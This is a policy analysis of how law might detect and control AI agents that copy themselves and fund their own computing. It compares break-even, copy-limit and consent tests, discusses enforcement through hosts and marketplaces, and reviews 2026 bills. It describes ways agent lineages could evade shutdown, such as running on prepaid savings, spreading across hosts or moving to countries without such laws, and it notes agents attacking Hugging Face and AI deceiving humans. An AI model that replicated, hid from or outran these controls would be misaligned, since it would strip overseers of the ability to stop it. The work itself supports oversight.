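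- A donor gave an agent $1 million, told it to copy itself, and disappeared. It now has 1,000 copies and no revenue.
- About 700 agents attack Hugging Face, among tens of thousands that OpenAI launched.

| Case | Dangerous replication? | Break-even test | Limit of 100 copies | Consent rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company fleet | No | False alarm | False alarm | Correct |
| Lone profitable bot | No | False alarm | Correct | Correct |
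| Subsidised lineage | Yes | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| Endowed fleet | Yes | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| Hugging Face agents | Dangerous, but not by replication | Missed | Caught, along with the harmless agents | Missed |

The break-even test misclassifies all five cases. Changing the threshold wouldn't help, because the harmless agents here make money while the dangerous ones lose it. A threshold low enough to cover the subsidised lineage, which loses $1 a day per agent, would still cover the company and the lone bot.

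A defender of the self-funding threshold could say that the lone bot is an early warning rather than a false alarm, since it has the money to start copying tomorrow. That is fair if the law only requires the owner to register the bot, but much less persuasive if the law treats the bot as already dangerous.

The copy limit's only clear error is that it catches the company fleet, and changing the number would not fix this. The company has 500 agents and the subsidised lineage has 300, so any limit that catches the lineage also catches the company. Exempting agents that an identifiable person can promptly shut down would fix the error, but the limit would then miss the Hugging Face agents if OpenAI qualified for the exemption. The same exemption would clear the company under the break-even test, but that test would still miss the subsidised lineage and the endowed fleet.

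The consent rule missed two lineages because it accepts approval given in advance. If the supporter and the donor had needed permits with a limit and an expiry date, the rule would have caught both lineages as soon as they exceeded their permits.

These cases are somewhat unfair to the break-even test, since none involves a lineage that spreads on its own earnings. Suppose such a lineage starts with one agent that makes a surplus, and doubles every 30 days. The break-even test could apply after 90 days, when the lineage has eight members, but the copy limit would not apply until about day 200. A limit of seven would apply as early as the break-even test, but one user running a model with 100 sub-agents could exceed it in a minute.

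A fixed limit can also be too high. The simulated server fleet that ran on a €10,000 gift never had more than about 33 nodes, so it would not have reached a limit of 100.

### Which test is sharper?

Many good laws, such as speed limits, use arbitrary numbers, so a limit on copies could too. Break-even does seem a more natural threshold than any particular number of copies, since nothing special happens when an agent goes from 100 copies to 101. But it matters more whether inspectors would agree on the measurement and whether the measurement has much to do with the danger.

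The break-even test has one advantage in measurement, because a lineage's total income and costs don't depend on how anyone divides it into agents. If the eight servers in the earlier example cost $2,000 a day, they cost that much whether they hold eight copies or 2,000. Inspectors could therefore agree on the costs even if they disagreed about what counts as an agent.

To apply the break-even test to a lineage, the regulator has to know which agents are copies, because payments between copies don't count as revenue. An agent whose only customer is another agent could be self-funding, but if that customer is a copy, it has no revenue at all.

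Both tests work better if lineage is traced by which agent set up another and passed on its memory, instructions or money. If lineage were defined by shared weights instead, two unrelated businesses whose agents both used Claude would belong to the same lineage, and all sales between them would be left out of the accounts. An agent that switched to a cheaper model would also leave its own lineage, even though it kept its wallet, memory and customers. Arbel and colleagues warn that behaviour is an unreliable substitute, since agents that act alike may have different goals.

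The copy-counting test is better than the break-even test for identifying dangerous replication, provided it counts agents that can continue independently and excludes sub-agents that stop when their task ends. It measures spread directly, and it can detect a lineage whether customers, donations or theft fund its computing. The break-even test is better at identifying a single agent that could last for years without a sponsor, which may be useful to know but is a different problem.

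The need to identify copies also weakens the claim that the break-even test avoids the difficulties of counting. A regulator with a reliable list of a lineage's members can count them immediately, but would also need 90 days of income and cost data to apply the break-even test.

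## Enforcing a break-even rule

A break-even test needs 90 days of income and cost data, which is usually split among several companies. The agent that writes product descriptions, for example, earns $5 a day and costs $4 a day to run, but if it sells through a marketplace and keeps its money in its own wallet, each party knows only part of its finances.

| Party | What it can see | What it usually misses |
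|---|---|---|
| Model provider | About $2.60 a day of usage, including failed attempts | Rent and most sales |
| Host | $1 a day in rent, and when the server is running | Sales and the inference bill |
| Marketplace | Sales, and the $5 a day it pays the agent for them | The running costs |
| Exchange or payment firm | Transfers into and out of an account | What each transfer was for |
| Sponsor | The bills it pays and whatever it asks the agent | Anything it has stopped checking |

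The sponsor sees the most of an agent's income and costs, but also has a reason to misstate them. An exchange, which converts cryptocurrency into ordinary money, might see every payment the agent makes or receives, but it couldn't tell a sale from a gift and would miss any bill the sponsor paid by card. A platform such as iLands comes closest to seeing both income and costs, because it sells agents their credits and lets them earn more by selling services.

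To join the records, a regulator has to show that four accounts belong to the same agent. The marketplace has a profile name, the host an email address, the model provider a login and the exchange a wallet address. The regulator can link the provider's account to the host's, because the provider's logs normally show the internet address each request came from and the host knows which customer was using that address. But if the agent buys inference through a reseller, the provider's logs may show only the reseller's address. A regulator who could match each record correctly nine times in ten would correctly match all four for about two-thirds of agents (0.9⁴ ≈ 66%).

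An incomplete set of records can make an agent's profit look too high or too low. For example, an agent that makes $1 a day would appear to make $3.60 without the model provider's records and to lose $4 without the marketplace's records.

A host can count the servers each customer rents from it without anyone's help, but it can't count those rented from other hosts. If a lineage of 120 agents is spread evenly over 12 hosts, each host sees ten, and none would notice that the lineage had passed a limit of 100. Hosts would have to pool their counts, which is still simpler than combining four kinds of record from four kinds of company. If the agents use a closed model, its provider may be better able to count them, since it can see the same instructions arriving from many accounts.

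### Speed, cost and proof

A host can count in minutes, but a regulator who wants an agent's accounts has to wait for several companies to reply, perhaps from several countries. The wait need not be 90 days, however, because companies keep billing records as a matter of course. If the agent has been running since spring, last quarter's invoices already exist.

Counting also takes less work than checking whether agents break even. If each request for records took half an hour, asking four companies about each of 10,000 agents would take 20,000 hours, or about ten people working full time for a year. Hosts could automate most of a count, and nobody would have to decide whether a payment was a gift.

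Accounts are better proof than a count of running copies. An invoice still exists a year later, and the company that issued it usually had no reason to falsify it. A process may leave little behind when it ends, so a lineage that shut down half its copies before an inspection would look half its size. A regulator could reasonably count copies first and ask for accounts only if it expected to go to court.

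### Staying just below the line

French labour law shows how legal thresholds can change behaviour. Firms with 50 or more employees have extra duties, such as setting up a works council. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) found that French firms between 1995 and 2007 clustered just below 50 employees, and that the number of firms dropped sharply at 50. It estimated that the rules cost firms about as much as a 2.3% tax on labour. Some firms that reported 49 workers may have had more, but a regulator of AI agents would also have to worry about false reports.

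Agents would probably cluster more tightly around the break-even threshold than firms, because a sponsor can change an agent's finances in an afternoon. The arm's-length and list-price rules deal with many cases of round-tripping and inflated bills, but other methods involve only genuine prices. For example, the sponsor could switch the agent to a model that writes better product descriptions for its customers but costs $3.51 a day instead of $2.50. If its sales stayed the same, the agent would then lose a cent a day.

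Spending on copies creates a worse gap. If the law counted the cost of setting up a new copy as a running cost, a lineage that spent its whole surplus on copies, plus one cent from its savings, would show a loss while doubling every 30 days. The law must therefore exclude these setup costs, or the fastest-growing lineages will look the least profitable.

A sponsor can also split one business between accounts. If an ordinary web shop collects the customers' money and the agent's account pays only for computing, the agent's account shows only losses. The rule on resale covers this once the regulator knows that the same person owns both accounts. An exemption for small agents would encourage sponsors to split the agents themselves. If the law ignored agents that earned less than $1,000 in 90 days, a sponsor could avoid it by replacing an agent that earned $1,500 with two that earned $750 each.

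US banking law has a model for dealing with this. Banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, and federal law bans "structuring", which means breaking up a transaction to avoid the report, even if the money is lawful. Waldemar Ratzlaf, who owed a casino $160,000, bought cashier's cheques for less than $10,000 each from different banks. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court reversed his conviction because the trial court had not required the government to prove that he knew structuring was illegal. Congress removed the need to prove such knowledge the same year, but prosecutors still have to prove that the person meant to avoid the report.

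An equivalent ban would make it an offence to arrange an agent's sales, costs or wallets in order to keep it below break-even. Intent might be easier to prove than it is in banking, because sponsors control agents largely through written instructions. An instruction to refuse new orders once revenue reaches $3.99 a day would be hard to explain any other way. But an agent told only to keep its sponsor's legal costs down might start refusing orders at the same point without any person having intended it. The regulator should therefore be able to disregard such an arrangement when calculating the surplus, whether or not anyone has committed an offence.

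The US ban also shows how such a rule can go wrong. It caught shopkeepers who had deposited lawful earnings in small amounts, and in 2019 Congress restricted the IRS's power to seize money in these cases. A sponsor who limits an agent's orders because she is going on holiday shouldn't have to prove her innocence.

### A reward for subsidies

A break-even law gives sponsors a reason to keep their agents subsidised. To move our agent from a daily surplus of $1 to a daily loss of one cent, the sponsor gives up $1.01 a day, or about $369 a year. If complying with the law would cost more than that, perhaps because of an annual audit, the subsidy would be cheaper.

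A sponsor can stop an agent that needs its money, but only if the sponsor pays a little at a time. If the sponsor instead put five years' running costs in the agent's wallet and let it lose a cent a day, the agent would comply with the law and be harder to stop than before. The law would also discourage sponsors from making their agents cheaper to run, since every saving brings an agent closer to the threshold.

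How big this problem is depends on what happens when an agent reaches the threshold. Few people would give up $369 a year to avoid a ten-minute form, but many would to keep their agent from being deleted.

### Agents with nobody behind them

These rules all work only if there is a sponsor to bind. Qu and colleagues argue that laws that rely on liability have the same weakness, because an agent may keep running after its owner has lost interest in it or control of it. They add that legal risk may not deter people who release agents as experiments, or out of ideology or malice, when releasing one is cheap.

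Courts currently look for a human or a company to hold liable. In 2025, for example, a federal judge in Florida allowed a product liability claim to proceed against the developers of a chatbot after a teenager's suicide. Qu and colleagues think liability will become harder to assign as agents change their strategies and produce descendants, because an agent's behaviour may eventually have little to do with what its developer wrote.

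Qu and colleagues consider giving agents a limited legal personality, like a company's, so that someone could sue the agent, fine it, or require it to carry insurance or post a bond. They worry, with reason, that developers would use full personhood as a shield against liability. If an agent with $300 in its wallet causes $50,000 of damage, the victims can recover at most $300. A bond would help, but somebody has to put up the money before the agent is released, and an agent whose developer has posted a bond is not really ownerless.

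Qu and colleagues instead prefer that authorities be able to freeze or seize the agent's funds, and that people who materially enabled or benefited from its release remain liable, especially if they left out required safeguards.

Freezing an agent's funds is difficult because, as Qu and colleagues note, nobody can disable a cryptocurrency wallet at the network level. The authorities would need a company's help. The issuers of some stablecoins, which are tokens meant to stay worth a dollar, can freeze the tokens in a particular wallet. An exchange can refuse to convert an agent's bitcoin, and a hosting company can refuse to accept it as payment. Even then, an agent that has paid its rent in advance can run until the lease ends.

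Liability for those who benefit could extend to many parties. If the agent's $5 a day is what remains of $6.25 in sales after a 20% commission, the marketplace makes $1.25 a day, more than the agent's surplus. The model provider receives about $2.60 and the host $1. They may not know that the agent has no owner, and making them all liable for whatever it did would push them to refuse all agents. The condition about safeguards suggests a better limit, under which a host would not be liable if it had checked its customer's identity and acted promptly when told about a problem.

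Such a duty on hosts doesn't need a break-even test. A host that finds a server with nobody responsible for it should do the same thing whether the rent comes from sales, a gift or a stolen card. The preventive measures Qu and colleagues suggest don't depend on profits either. They include watching for unusual patterns in how agents rent computing, adding costs for fully automated customers, and checking that a human is present in sensitive settings.

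### The bills of 2026

Three proposals from September 2026 would restrict the most dangerous AI systems, and their published descriptions define neither replication nor the acquisition of resources.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would permanently prohibit superintelligent AI and pause other advanced development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, applies the ban to systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The press release reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* is narrower, requiring a system to exceed human abilities across most domains. Under both versions, a system also qualifies if it is able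 to disempower humanity. An agent that earns $5 a day from product descriptions is far from meeting any of these criteria.

The bill also bans systems with certain lesser traits, which it calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists three: helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying their own functions. Self-funding could be added to this list, but only as the ability to earn more than the system costs to run, since the other items are also abilities. It would fit badly because a price cut by a model provider could turn a lawful agent into a prohibited one overnight, and people who break the bill's prohibitions face up to 20 years in prison.

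Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI now in use has the traits the bill would ban. If break-even were added to the list of banned traits, that objection would extend to every profitable customer-service agent. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) says the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

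*'Civilizational extinction risk': Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act* (Stan, 2026) relays a summary of the planned bill that Representative Ro Khanna gave to CNBC. The bill would ban models that recursively improve themselves, or that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls, until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity. The agency would also license the training and deployment of models and add controls to stop them escaping from laboratories, which is the closest the summary comes to addressing replication.

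A break-even rule would fit more easily here than in the Sanders–Casar bill, because the agency could attach conditions to a licence, such as requiring the holder to report any agent that starts to cover its own costs. But the agency would focus on four large developers, and someone who builds an agent on a freely downloadable model may not have a licence. Khanna would also introduce criminal penalties for employees who knowingly deploy an unauthorised system. Depending on how the bill defines "unauthorised system", these penalties might apply to a developer who releases an agent and then stops supervising it.

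The UK Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill defines its target as AI that can seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities" (Mondaq, 2026). The campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill, and Alex Sobel MP introduced it as a private member's bill, a type that rarely becomes law.

The UK definition does not mention replication but could cover it, because a lineage that made copies faster than the authorities could shut them down would arguably make the authorities ineffective. Profit is much weaker evidence that a lineage could do this, since in the growth model a lineage that breaks even can still shrink. The bill also provides for monitoring "precursors", but these are resources and inputs that developers could use to build superintelligence, unlike the traits on the Sanders–Casar list.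 An agent's earnings would count only if somebody spent them on such inputs.

Representative Brad Sherman's *AI Research and Threat Assessment Act* describes a programme at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop ways to monitor AI systems for self-replication, among other traits, and to prevent it. Such a programme can study replication without a legal threshold, and it could collect the data on earnings and costs that a threshold would need.

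### Revenue thresholds for companies

Lawmakers already use financial thresholds to decide who must follow AI rules, but they apply them to companies rather than AI agents. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026), the AI Kill Switch Act would require AI companies that generate at least $500 million a year to be able to shut down, slow or suspend their most advanced models. They would also have to report certain incidents and preserve forensic records, including model weights and telemetry (automatic records of how a system is running). California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act also reserves some duties for developers with revenue above $500 million, and Illinois' SB 315 takes a similar approach.

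These thresholds are easier to apply than break-even. A company with $500 million in revenue has accountants and usually an auditor, while an agent may have only a wallet. The thresholds also don't account for costs, so a developer that has $600 million in revenue and loses $1 billion is clearly covered. California also counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates, so a company can't get under the threshold by splitting in two.

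The thresholds also have a more modest purpose, which is to identify companies that can afford to comply and whose models are likely to matter. The $500 million figure isn't meant to mark the point at which a developer becomes dangerous.

A law on agents could look only at revenue. If the limit were $1,000 in 90 days, a marketplace could apply it using its own records, without asking what an agent spent on inference or rent. Sponsors could no longer stay below the limit by raising their agents' costs. The limit would give a regulator a short list of agents whose costs were worth investigating, but it would not test self-funding, since an agent that earned $1,000 might have spent $3,000.

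### Five legal uses of break-even

| Use | What happens at break-even | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Running the agent becomes illegal | Mistakes are expensive, and sponsors have the most to gain from avoidance |
| Rebuttable presumption | The law treats the agent as beyond human control unless someone proves otherwise | Sponsors of harmless agents have to defend themselves |
| One factor among several | A regulator weighs it with the number of copies, hosts and signs of evasion | Sponsors can't predict the outcome |
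| Duty to report | Someone has to tell the regulator about the agent | Dishonest sponsors may stay silent |
| Capability test before release | A developer checks whether a model could earn its keep | The answer changes with prices and demand |

A ban is the worst of these options. With a 90-day window, 12% of agents like the loss-making one in the earlier example would break even by luck, and their owners would become offenders. A ban would also cover profitable fleets that companies can switch off whenever they like, but miss endowed lineages.

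A presumption handles company fleets much better, because a company could rebut it by shutting its agents down in front of an inspector and restarting them. If an agent has no owner, nobody will rebut the presumption, and it will rightly stand. But a presumption needs a consequence, such as suspension, and a regulator would first have to prove the surplus with joined records. By then, the regulator would probably know whether anyone controlled the agent.

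Treating break-even as one factor makes sense for a regulator deciding which agents to investigate. It works less well as a rule for sponsors, who need to know in advance whether they are breaking the law. It also requires the regulator to have already found the agent.

The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act offers a precedent for a test before release. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, the Act's federal evaluations before deployment would directly test whether a frontier model can do AI research autonomously. Evaluators could likewise give a model a server, a small budget and a simulated market to see whether it covers its costs. Because the result would go out of date whenever computing prices changed, evaluators should publish the cost at which the model would break even rather than a pass or a fail.

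The strongest use of a break-even rule is to trigger a duty to report, because this use requires the least evidence. If an agent only seemed to break even, an honest sponsor has spent ten minutes on an unnecessary report. The regulator learns about profitable agents whose owners would otherwise keep quiet, and it can ask for other records if something looks wrong. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would similarly let federal evaluators request developers' internal figures on AI-driven development, including estimates of work done without human review.

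### A sample clause

A reporting duty might read as follows.

1. This section applies to an agent, or a group consisting of an agent and its copies, that can pay for computing without a person approving each payment and whose revenue from outside the group over the past 90 days at least equalled its running costs at list price.
2. Anyone who controls the agent, or who supplied its first funds, must notify the regulator within 14 days of when they knew, or should have known, that this section applies.
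3. The notice must state how many copies are running, which hosts and model providers they use, and who can shut them down.
4. The cost of creating copies is not a running cost. The regulator may disregard any arrangement that serves no purpose except to keep revenue below running costs.
5. A host that cannot identify a person responsible for an agent on its servers must notify the regulator, whatever the agent earns. The regulator may then require companies that deal with the agent to produce their records, and to suspend service if nobody takes responsibility within 14 days.
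6. A notice is not evidence that an agent is dangerous.

The payment condition in paragraph 1 excludes a company's fleet of customer-service agents if the company pays their bills. Paragraph 5 deliberately leaves out break-even.

iLands has 80,000 user-created agents that buy their own credits. On a platform like this, either the user or the platform might be the one who controls an agent, and each could assume the other will report it. The regulator should make the platform responsible for reporting, because it has the records and could send the notices automatically, while most users wouldn't know their agent's costs at list price.

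The number of notices could still be a problem. If every agent resembled the loss-making one in the earlier example, about 9,600 would pass by luck in a 90-day window. The agents on iLands seem to be much further from covering their costs, so the real number would probably be far lower. Every notice would also name the platform as able to shut the agent down, and the regulator could reasonably file the notices without acting on them.

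The harder case is an agent whose developer has died. It runs a freely downloadable model on processors rented from three hosts, pays the hosts in cryptocurrency, and sells product descriptions on a marketplace. It earns $5 a day and spends $4. Nobody is left to send a notice under paragraph 2, so enforcement depends on whether a host discovers that its customer isn't a person.

If a host only emailed the customer to ask, the agent itself might reply. To comply with paragraph 5, the host would have to check identities properly, which would expose the agent even if it were funded by a gift. If one of the three hosts were in a country with no such law, the agent could keep running there after the other two had suspended it. The regulator could then order the marketplace to stop paying the agent, but savings of $300 would give the agent 75 days to find customers elsewhere.
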